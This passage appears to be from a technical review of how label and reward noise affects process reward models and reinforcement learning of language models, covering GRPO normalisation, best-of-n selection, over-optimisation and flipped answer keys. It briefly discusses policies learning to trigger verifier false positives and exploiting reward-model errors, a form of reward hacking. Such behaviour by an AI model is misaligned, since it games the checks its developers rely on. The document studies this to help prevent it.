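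The sweep only partly explains the choice of 20 rollouts. It used randomly sampled seed solutions, but for the final datasets Setlur and colleagues used part of the budget to look for the first step from which the policy no longer succeeded. This worked better than random sampling, especially when there were few seed solutions.

Reinforcement learning has a similar trade-off between the number of answers per question and the number of questions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares 5 and 64 answers per question on GSM8K. The model learned more from each question with 64 answers, but both settings reached similar peak performance, and 5 answers needed less computation. The extra answers were training data as well as measurements, so the result is only loosely comparable to drawing more rollouts for one label.

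### What the plateau in image-problem data means

Li and colleagues held K at 16 and trained PRMs on subsets of different sizes from the 565,096 solutions in their image-problem data. They chose some subsets at random and others with a selection score. They trained each PRM for one pass over its data and tested it on steps with human labels. The table gives F1 scores for PRMs built from InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 52.3 and 49.7 before training.

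| Solutions used | InternVL, random | InternVL, selected | Qwen, random | Qwen, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

InternVL gets most of the improvement from a random 5 percent of the solutions, while Qwen needs about 25 percent. Smaller subsets also meant fewer training updates, so Li and colleagues trained InternVL for four passes over a random quarter of the solutions, which matched the number of updates in one pass over the full set. The full set still gave moderately better results.

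The selection score favours solutions that contain both good and bad steps and whose good steps have high soft labels. Let h be the share of steps with a positive hard label, and R the average soft label of those steps (or 1 if there are none). The score is

(h(1−h) + 0.05) × R

For example, a five-step solution with three positive steps has h = 0.6. If those steps have an average soft label of 0.75, the score is 0.29 × 0.75 = 0.22. If their average is 0.125, the score falls to 0.04, because the positive labels depend on one or two lucky rollouts in sixteen. A solution with five positive steps and an average of 0.95 scores 0.05, because it contains no mistake to learn from.

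Both parts of the selection score matter. With a quarter of the data, InternVL scored 65.5 when solutions were selected by the full score and 64.7 when they were selected mainly for their mixture of good and bad steps. Selecting the solutions with the highest R gave 62.8, slightly worse than a random quarter. Only 7.67 percent of solutions in the full set contain both good and bad steps, so selecting for clean labels alone probably leaves very few examples of mistakes.

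InternVL does as well with a selected tenth of the data as with the full set, while Qwen needs a selected quarter. The small differences at the top of the table are weak evidence, because larger random subsets sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. With Qwen, for example, a random 15 percent scored 59.8, below the 62.0 for a random 10 percent.

Selection reduces training computation but not the number of rollouts. The score needs the soft labels of every solution, so the program must first draw about 51 million rollouts for 3.17 million steps. A developer who hasn't labelled anything can't use the score to decide what to label. The random subsets are more relevant to that decision, since labelling a random tenth would also have taken only a tenth of the rollouts.

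Li and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to noisy training updates, not to a shortage of data. They use a bound with one term for the amount of data and another for the number of updates. Label noise increases the update term, and with millions of steps they take the data term to be small. If they are right, more rollouts per label might raise the plateau.

They didn't vary K, however, and the plateau has other possible explanations. If the PRM has already learned the completer's success rate well, the remaining gap to human labels is systematic error, and neither more solutions nor more rollouts would close it. On the full set, PRMs trained on soft labels scored 61.5 with InternVL and 62.2 with Qwen, more than three points below those trained on hard labels. Li and colleagues think the soft-label PRMs fitted sampling noise, but a soft label's dependence on the completer could produce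 the same result. Comparing PRMs trained on all the solutions with K = 4 and on a random quarter with K = 16 would show whether more solutions or more rollouts per label is better, since both use the same total number of rollouts.

### Human labels, judge labels and rollouts

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same Qwen mathematics model on labels from different sources and compared them. The Monte Carlo and judge labels in the middle rows cover the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels come from PRM800K.

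| Labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The human labels worked best for training reward models to find errors, even though there were less than a third as many examples as in the larger Monte Carlo set. They cover only problems from MATH, yet their advantage was greatest on Olympiad problems. On grade-school problems, the Qwen Monte Carlo labels worked better.

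In best-of-8 selection the order reversed, although only 1.6 points separated the highest and lowest scores. Best-of-8 is scored only on final answers, which Monte Carlo labels are designed to predict, so a PRM gains nothing by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the PRM trained on human labels found the error 38.2 percent of the time, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd found it 3.8 percent of the time. Whether the smaller human set is better therefore depends on whether the developer wants to find mistakes or pick answers.

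The human and Monte Carlo sets differ in their problems and solutions as well as their labels, so comparing them doesn't show how many rollouts would match one human label. Only the label source changes between the judge and the rollouts, so the judge's advantage on ProcessBench must come from the labels. More rollouts probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because random errors already average out over 860,000 solutions, and a larger K makes hard labels accept more wrong steps that a rollout later repairs.

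Zhang and colleagues cite the two Monte Carlo sets as evidence that more data still helps. The model trained on the larger set scored 11 points higher on ProcessBench, but that set also came from different problems and much stronger models, so the number of examples may explain only part of the gain. They also suggest that more than eight rollouts per step might not be worth the extra compute, though they didn't test this.

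Consensus filtering kept the roughly 40 percent of the 860,000 solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed. A PRM trained on this set found errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues later used the same filter to train their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6 in best-of-8 selection. A PRM trained on automatic labels can therefore score higher on both tests than one trained on the human set, if a second source checks the labels.

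The filter requires eight rollouts per step and a judge's verdict on every solution, then discards 60 percent of the solutions, so a developer has to label 2.5 solutions for each one kept. Its results therefore don't show that fewer, cleaner labels are cheaper. The judge's labels alone gave similar error-finding without any rollouts. A test on a random 40 percent of the judge-labelled solutions would show how much of the benefit comes from agreement between the rollouts and the judge, and how much comes from the judge alone.

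## How does reward noise act on the policy being trained?

Fresh noise, which is drawn anew each time an output is scored, makes training slower and less steady but doesn't change its average direction. Rollouts and repeated judge calls during training add this kind of noise. A reward model trained on noisy labels has fixed error, because it has learned some of the noise in those labels. This error recurs whenever the same or a similar output appears, so it changes the direction of training, and the policy moves further in that direction the longer training continues.

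### Fresh noise and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on a policy gradient. For any sampled output, there is a direction in which the policy's parameters can move to make that output more probable. The program multiplies this direction by the output's reward and averages the results over M outputs:

estimated gradient = average of [reward × ∇ log π(output)]

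Here π(output) is the probability that the policy gives to the output, and ∇ log π(output) is the direction in parameter space that increases this probability fastest. High rewards produce larger updates in this direction than low ones, so probability moves towards better outputs.

Noise in the reward adds an extra term to each product, noise × direction. If the noise averages zero for every output, so does the extra term. Timor and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2, for independent noise with variance σ² on each reward. The expected gradient is the same as with exact rewards, and the variance of the estimate rises by at most

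σ²HW² / (M(1−γ)²)

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, W² is the expected value of the largest squared length of the direction vector at any step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If a whole answer counts as one step with one reward, this reduces to σ²W²/M, so sampling more outputs shrinks the effect of the noise.

Suppose a policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and an AI judge approves A 60 percent of the time and B 50 percent of the time. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.55, from each reward, which reduces variance without changing the expected gradient. If the rewards were exactly 0.6 and 0.5, every sampled answer would push the policy towards A by 0.025. If each answer instead gets one True-or-False verdict, scored 1 or 0, the average push is still 0.025, but a single push has a typical error of about 0.25. Averaging over about 98 answers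 reduces that error to 0.025, the same size as the average push.

Soft labels don't quite fit the theorem, because their variance, p(1−p)/K, depends on the output. But the expected gradient is still correct for maximising p, the completer's success rate, because the label's error averages zero for every output. A hard label averages 1−(1−p)^K, so a policy trained directly on hard labels learns to maximise that quantity instead of p.

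Bias affects the gradient differently from noise. Timor and colleagues add a fixed bias to the reward in Proposition 2, which depends on the situation and the action. The expected gradient then equals the true gradient plus the gradient of the policy's average bias. Sampling more trajectories reduces the variance but doesn't remove the bias term.

A bias that is the same for every output does no harm here, because its average doesn't change when the policy changes. If a judge added 0.2 to every score, the average push in the example above would stay the same. If the judge added 0.2 only to answer B, perhaps because B sounds more confident, the average push would become 0.025 towards B, the worse answer. Scoring more answers would then make the push favour B more consistently.

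### False positives and false negatives

For right-or-wrong answers, the effect of random errors has a simple form. Let u be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and v the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then earns 1−v on average and a wrong one earns u. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, its average reward is

p(1−v) + (1−p)u = u + (1−u−v)p

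The first term, u, doesn't depend on the policy, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The gradient of the rest is 1−u−v times the gradient for exact rewards. With u = 0.1 and v = 0.2, the gradient points in the right direction and is 70 percent of its normal size.

The same factor appeared in the formula for noisy labels on single answers, where it fell to about 0.001 for hard labels from 64 rollouts. A policy rewarded directly with those labels would learn almost nothing about which steps are correct.

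*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sign of 1−u−v, which it calls the verifier's net discriminative power, determines how training changes the policy. If 1−u−v is positive, correct answers become more common. If it is zero, the policy only drifts at random. If it is negative, the verifier gives wrong answers higher rewards on average, and training makes the policy worse.

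The derivation assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rates on all answers to a question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates this random noise from systematic errors, which depend on features of the question or answer. A policy can learn to produce a feature that triggers false positives, which raises u during training even if the error rate was low at the start.

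### What group normalisation does to noise

GRPO turns each reward in a group of G answers into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Subtracting the group's mean reward shows which answers scored above average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group about the same influence, whether its rewards were far apart or nearly equal. A group whose rewards are all identical produces no gradient (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026), but such ties are rare when scores are noisy.

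Suppose that eight answers are equally good and deserve 0.70 each, but a judge's scores vary by a hundredth or two.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Advantage | 0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | 1.63 | −1.63 | 0 | 0.82 | −0.82 |

The standard deviation is 0.012, so dividing by it turns a difference of 0.02 into an advantage of 1.63. For comparison, four correct and four wrong answers with exact rewards would get advantages of 1 and −1. Noise a tenth as large would produce the same advantages in the table. Many implementations add a small constant to the divisor, but this only helps when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

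Each of the eight answers is equally likely to get the lucky score, so these updates have no consistent direction. But they still add random movement to training, and they get as much weight as updates from questions where the answers really differ.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the general rule. If true quality has variance s² within a group and the noise has variance e², the advantages are divided by a standard deviation of about √(s² + e²), and noise accounts for e²/(s² + e²) of their variance. At e = 0.05, this share is 6 percent for a question with s = 0.2 and 96 percent for one with s = 0.01. The division makes advantages equally large on both questions, whereas without it those on the second would be about a quarter as large as those on the first.

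The same work tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 57.0 to 61.2 percent, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1. On mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards, the division made little difference. These results fit the noise explanation, but removing the division also changes the size of the updates and the relative weight of different questions, so noise may not explain the whole gain.

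*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the variance of the gradient for a single question. When training divides by the standard deviation, this limit is inversely proportional to the question's reward variance. If two questions have the same underlying noise but reward variances of 0.25 and 0.01, the limit is 25 times higher for the second.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify noise more when rewards are fractions (soft labels) than when they are 0 or 1. If eight answers get 0-or-1 rewards that are not all equal, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. Soft labels have no such limit. Suppose that seven answers have no successes in eight rollouts each and the eighth answer has one. That single success, which may be luck, gives the answer an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of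 eight and the same as if all eight of its rollouts had succeeded.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves a version of this for models that recommend lists of items, where the reward is the share of responders who named an item. With 40 responders, the division can make one person's vote count as much as all 40. Training with these averaged rewards diverged in one run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It worked on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a control on list length, so the theorem describes a worst case.

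Noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage, so that training discourages a better-than-average answer. Subtracting the group mean removes the noise that the answers share and leaves a spread of e√(1−1/G). *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses this to calculate how often the sign is wrong. With G = 8 and noise as large as the spread in quality, the sign is wrong 14 percent of the time for an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's mean, and 30 percent of the time for an answer half as far away. Most answers are within one standard deviation of the mean, so their error rates are above 14 percent. Averaging four independent judge calls halves the noise and reduces the 14 percent error rate to under 2 percent.

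### Does noise change where training ends?

With 0-or-1 rewards, group normalisation changes how much a verifier's errors slow training. Rad and colleagues show that a correct answer's average advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by (1−u−v)/σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The table gives this gap for u = 0.1 and v = 0.2.

| Share of answers that are correct | Gap, exact rewards | Gap, noisy rewards | Gap that remains |
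|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |

On very hard and very easy questions, nearly all exact rewards are the same, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the few that differ. Verifier errors make the rewards vary more, which removes most of this enlargement. The training signal therefore weakens by more than the factor 1−u−v suggests.

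The last errors are the slowest to disappear. In Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with exact rewards, where t is training time, but only 1/t with false negatives. Cutting the remaining errors by a factor of 100 then multiplies the training time by 100 instead of 10. False positives alone don't change the 1/t² rate, because once nearly every answer is correct, a verifier that accepts all correct answers gives nearly constant rewards and the divisor is small again.

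They conclude that random noise changes how fast the policy learns but not the final result, provided that 1−u−v is positive. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite result, that noise always lowers the final accuracy, because it includes the penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty stays the same size while noise weakens the reward, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

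How much noise lowers the final accuracy depends on the penalty. By their formula, a model that starts at 20 percent accuracy, with a penalty weight of 0.5, would end at almost 100 percent with exact rewards and at about 84 percent with u = 0.1 and v = 0.2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, noise would lower the final accuracy by less than one answer in a million, so the two theories practically agree when the penalty is weak.

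Both theories describe average updates over unlimited training, but real runs are finite. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that an accuracy gap from verifier noise persisted even with much more computation.

### Picking the winner of n noisy scores

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring output instead of averaging over outputs, so the winner is often a candidate whose score was too high by chance. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation e. The scores then have standard deviation √(s²+e²). If m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's score is on average m√(s²+e²) above the mean.

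Only part of that lead is real. For normal quality and noise, the expected true quality behind a score is a fixed fraction of the score's distance above the mean, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note. The fraction is s²/(s²+e²). Multiplying it by the winner's lead gives the expected true gain:

expected true gain = m × s²/√(s²+e²)

For n = 8, m is 1.42, so with exact scores the winner would be 1.42s better than an average candidate. If the noise is as large as the spread in quality, the winner's score is 2.01s above the mean but its true quality is only 1.01s above it, so half of the apparent gain is due to noise.

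| Candidates (n) | Exact scores | Noise equal to spread in quality | Noise twice the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.05 |

The gains are in units of s. When the noise equals the spread, eight candidates give about the same gain as four with exact scores. When the noise is twice the spread, 64 candidates are needed for the same gain. A developer could instead halve the noise by averaging four judge calls per candidate. Eight candidates would then be enough, for a total of only 32 calls.

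The gain in every column rises with n, however large the noise, so independent normal noise makes selection less useful but never harmful. With rare large errors, the gain can fall as n grows. Suppose that scores are exact except for one answer in a thousand, which gets a bonus of 10s regardless of its quality. The true gain is 1.4s with eight candidates and 2.3s with 100, but it falls to 1.4s with 1,000. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the bonus, and the program then picks a candidate with the bonus almost regardless of its quality. If the bonus tended to go to bad answers, selection from enough candidates would be worse than choosing at random.

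Scoring the winner again shows whether its lead came from noise that changes with each scoring. In the normal example with n = 8, the second score would average only 1.01s above the mean. If the error is the same each time, the second score repeats the first, so rescoring can't reveal whether error produced the lead.

### How a reward model turns noise into fixed error

Any sampling error that doesn't average out during a reward model's training becomes part of its scores. If a developer drew new labels and trained the reward model again, the errors would differ, and over many such trainings they might average to zero. But a policy is normally trained against only one reward model, so the leftover errors act on it like the bias in Timor and colleagues' Proposition 2, even though they began as fresh noise.

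Suppose that a reward model scores 1,000 rare kinds of answer, each of which appeared twice in its training data with K = 8. Every kind has p = 0.5, so none is better than another. The model scores each kind as the average of its two soft labels, which are based on 16 rollouts in total. The typical error in a score is 0.125, but the highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 0.88 on average. A policy trained on these scores learns to produce the highest-scoring kind of answer, so it appears to improve from 0.5 to 0.88 even though p is still 0.5.

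In this example, a larger K or more examples of each kind would shrink the errors, but sampling more outputs during policy training would not, because every output of an overrated kind gets the same inflated score.

Tang and colleagues show that the error in the policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a coverage coefficient. That coefficient is 1 if the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the reward model's training data, and it grows as the two distributions diverge.

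For example, suppose the policy comes to produce only a type of answer that made up 1 percent of the reward model's data. The coefficient is then 10, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on its training distribution could be wrong by 0.5 on everything the policy writes. This would happen if all of its errors were on that type of answer. The bound describes the worst case, which is more relevant than usual here because training tends to move a policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

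### Over-optimisation

Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model can make a policy worse while its scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it labelled. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

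The gold score first rose and then fell, both in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. They plotted it against the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8. Writing d for its square root, they fitted the gold score with these formulas, where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods:

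- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on guessing.

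The gold model always labelled the better answer as better, so label noise did not cause the fall in gold score. The proxies were wrong because they were small and were trained on limited data. Gao and colleagues note that independent normal noise can't explain the fall either, since the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. Some of the proxies' errors must have been of another kind, such as large errors on unusual outputs.

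In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up with 25 percent of the labels reversed. They trained five proxies with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. Taking the mean score still led to over-optimisation. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed, prevented it. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

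Averaging the five proxies may have failed because they all learned from the same labels. Averaging cancels errors that come from random seeds, but not errors that every proxy learns from the same reversed label. Training ran for five passes over the data, which made such labels easier to memorise. Ensembles improved final performance by up to about 75 percent with noisy labels, compared with about 30 percent with clean ones, which suggests that the noise had made the single proxies easier to exploit.

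A newer result links over-optimisation to the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, KL budget))

where M is the number of comparisons and the KL budget is how far the policy may move from the original. The data term has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, so no policy can expect to do better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as √(log M).

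They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the peak gold scores much better than formulas proportional to M or √M, though one proportional to log M often fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent.

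The formula also implies that optimisation should stop at a KL budget that grows in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, the useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in line with the number of comparisons. The same growth rate holds under random preference noise because the proof ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and the errors average out with enough comparisons per answer.

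### When reward errors are harmless or helpful

Even a fixed error doesn't always hurt. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. They analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs for one question, with exact gradients. In the simplest version, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, grows at the rate

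(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

An output therefore gains ground quickly only if it is both common and rewarded above average.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may converge on it |
| A bad output, more common than the best one, gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
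| A wrong reward is still below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| An output with very low initial probability gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre output, more common than the best one, gets a low reward | Can be helpful |

The last row is the surprising one. In one of their simulations, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 1 percent and the mediocre one with 20 percent. The average reward is then −0.62, so the mediocre output's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best output's at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy concentrates on the mediocre output. After that it changes slowly, because the mediocre output's reward nearly equals the average and the best output has become too rare for its logit to grow quickly.

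If the mediocre output wrongly receives a reward of −1, its logit shrinks slightly from the start, and the best output becomes more likely without competition from it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can shorten training by an arbitrarily large amount when the best output is rare enough at the start.

They found a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on instructions with two constraints, rewarding it either for each constraint it met or only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while the strict reward let it learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions the partial reward worked and the strict one failed, so initial difficulty alone doesn't determine which reward works.

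Sampling noise is unlikely to produce the helpful kind of error reliably. Fresh noise leaves each output's average reward unchanged. Fixed errors from noisy labels can raise or lower any output's reward, and they don't systematically fall on the mediocre outputs that keep the policy from reaching better ones. The bias in hard labels is closer to the harmful middling reward. With eight rollouts, a step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten earns 0.57 on average, which may be enough to keep a policy producing such steps if they are common.

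In Shang and colleagues' proof, a reward error is harmless if the output's initial probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A rare output with an inflated reward may therefore have no effect in a short run but come to dominate the policy in a long one.

The categories also suggest a better way to measure reward models. Shang and colleagues proposed a version of accuracy that ignores a wrongly ordered pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than standard accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative, so even this measure is a weak predictor of how well a policy will turn out.

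## How much reward noise can training tolerate in practice?

In experiments with checkable answers, policies usually lose only a few points of accuracy when researchers flip the rewards on a random 10 to 30 percent of problems and draw again each time training returns to a problem. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, and some experiments find steady losses in accuracy even when few keys are wrong. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger may ruin training even if they are rare at first. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Qwen models on mathematics and code, often with only one or two runs per setting.

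### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

A researcher can corrupt a checkable reward by flipping it or by changing the answer key. Suppose a policy answers the printer problem eight times, giving the correct answer, 51, four times, 41 three times and 69 once. If a researcher flips all eight rewards, the answers of 51 earn 0 and the others earn 1. If the researcher flips each reward independently at random, any combination of rewards is possible. If the researcher instead changes the key to 41, only the three answers of 41 earn 1.

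*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) flipped the rewards of all the answers to a question together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared this with flipping the rewards of individual answers, the method Rad and colleagues used. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) changed the answer key for some problems to a wrong answer the model had given.

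| Experiment | What was wrong | Redrawn or fixed | Model and task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards for a question | Random flips | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 75.9% with exact rewards, 72.0% at 40% flips, no learning at 50% |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards in a group | Redrawn at each visit | Qwen3 8B, Python | 0.890 with exact rewards, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40%, 0.355 at 50% |
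| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards of single answers | Redrawn at each visit | Qwen3 8B, Python | Best score 0.900 with exact rewards, 0.864 at 10% |
| Rad and colleagues | Rewards of single answers | Redrawn for each answer | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | 20.8% with exact rewards, 18.6% with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives |
| Rahman and colleagues | Answer key | Fixed | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters; mathematics, science, graphs | Most settings held up to 30%; Qwen held up to 70% on mathematics and science; the rest degraded at 50% |
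| Zhu and Kang | Answer key | Fixed | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Human errors in database queries | Fixed | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters | 5.7 to 12.1 points lost with 62% of examples wrong |

### Random flips

The survey *Checking the Checkers* reports that Lv and colleagues' Qwen model rose from 4.8 percent to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even with rewards flipped on 40 percent of questions. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30 percent flipped. The theory of random errors predicts only slower learning at that rate.

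Plesner and colleagues trained on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 answers each time a problem came up, and tested on 90 others. Their score is the average share of unit tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a code block. Flipping the rewards for whole groups of answers lowered the score by less than one point at rates up to 20 percent and by two points at 30 percent. The 95 percent interval from four runs at the 20 percent rate extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a modest loss is still possible.

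Whole-group flips are a mild kind of noise. Changing every reward r in a group to 1 − r reverses the sign of every advantage, so the group's update is the exact opposite of the correct one. At a flip rate f, the average update is therefore 1 − 2f times the correct one. Flipping the rewards of single answers has the same effect on average rewards, but it also disturbs groups in which all the answers are equally good. At a 10 percent flip rate, a group of 16 correct answers has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one flipped reward. If only one reward is flipped, that answer gets an advantage of nearly −4. A whole-group flip leaves the rewards in such a group equal, so it produces no update.

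This probably explains why flipping 10 percent of single answers lowered the best score by 3.6 points, more than flipping 30 percent of groups did. The single-answer result comes from only two runs, but a developer whose verifier makes independent errors on each answer still shouldn't rely on the 20 to 30 percent figure.

Rad and colleagues tested whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Their model solved 12.8 percent of problems before training and 20.8 percent after training with exact rewards. When they rejected 70 percent of correct answers without accepting any wrong ones, accuracy reached 16.0 percent. When they accepted 70 percent of wrong answers without rejecting any correct ones, it reached only 14.6 percent. With both error rates at 50 percent, training barely changed accuracy, and with 60 percent false positives and 50 percent false negatives, accuracy fell to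 0.16 percent.

The start of training better explains the difference between false positives and false negatives. They connect it to their theory of convergence rates, but under that theory training converges more slowly with false negatives late in training. On a problem that the model solves 13 percent of the time, with eight answers per group, a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by an average of 0.75 with the false negatives and 0.60 with the false positives. With the false negatives, rewards are rare but go only to correct answers, while with the false positives most rewards go to wrong answers.

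Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their test can't settle the question. They applied each kind of error to a whole group at once, so swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged.

El Mansouri and colleagues also flipped each reward independently, and accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. They had switched off clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. In a short test, restoring it raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping caused some of the drop.

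### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang re-examined *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500 even when trained on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. They checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checking program had missed an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 models and hand checks to remove 16.4 percent of the data.

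With only wrong answer keys left in the data, the model scored 9 points below clean training on MATH-500, and 10 and 8.5 points below on the competition sets AIME and AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the expected format. Correct answers hidden in the data therefore explain part of the earlier robustness. They can't explain the result of Lv and colleagues, who flipped rewards at random. Zhu and Kang object to that experiment because rule-based checkers are deterministic and don't make random errors.

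They then mixed wrong and correct keys and found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent. They conclude that no noise level is safe. The steady decline over the whole range is more convincing than the 1.5-point loss at 10 percent, which could be chance because each year's AIME has only 30 questions, making each worth 3.3 points.

Noise-robust algorithms recovered little of the performance lost to noisy rewards. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO with half the answer keys wrong, including methods that correct biased updates, change the clipping, or skip groups with identical rewards. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data, and none beat ordinary GRPO trained on the noisy data by more than 2 points on every test set.

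The database experiment used real human mistakes. Of 600 examples from BIRD, a public set of questions paired with database queries, 372 contained errors. All five models did better when trained on a version with those errors corrected.

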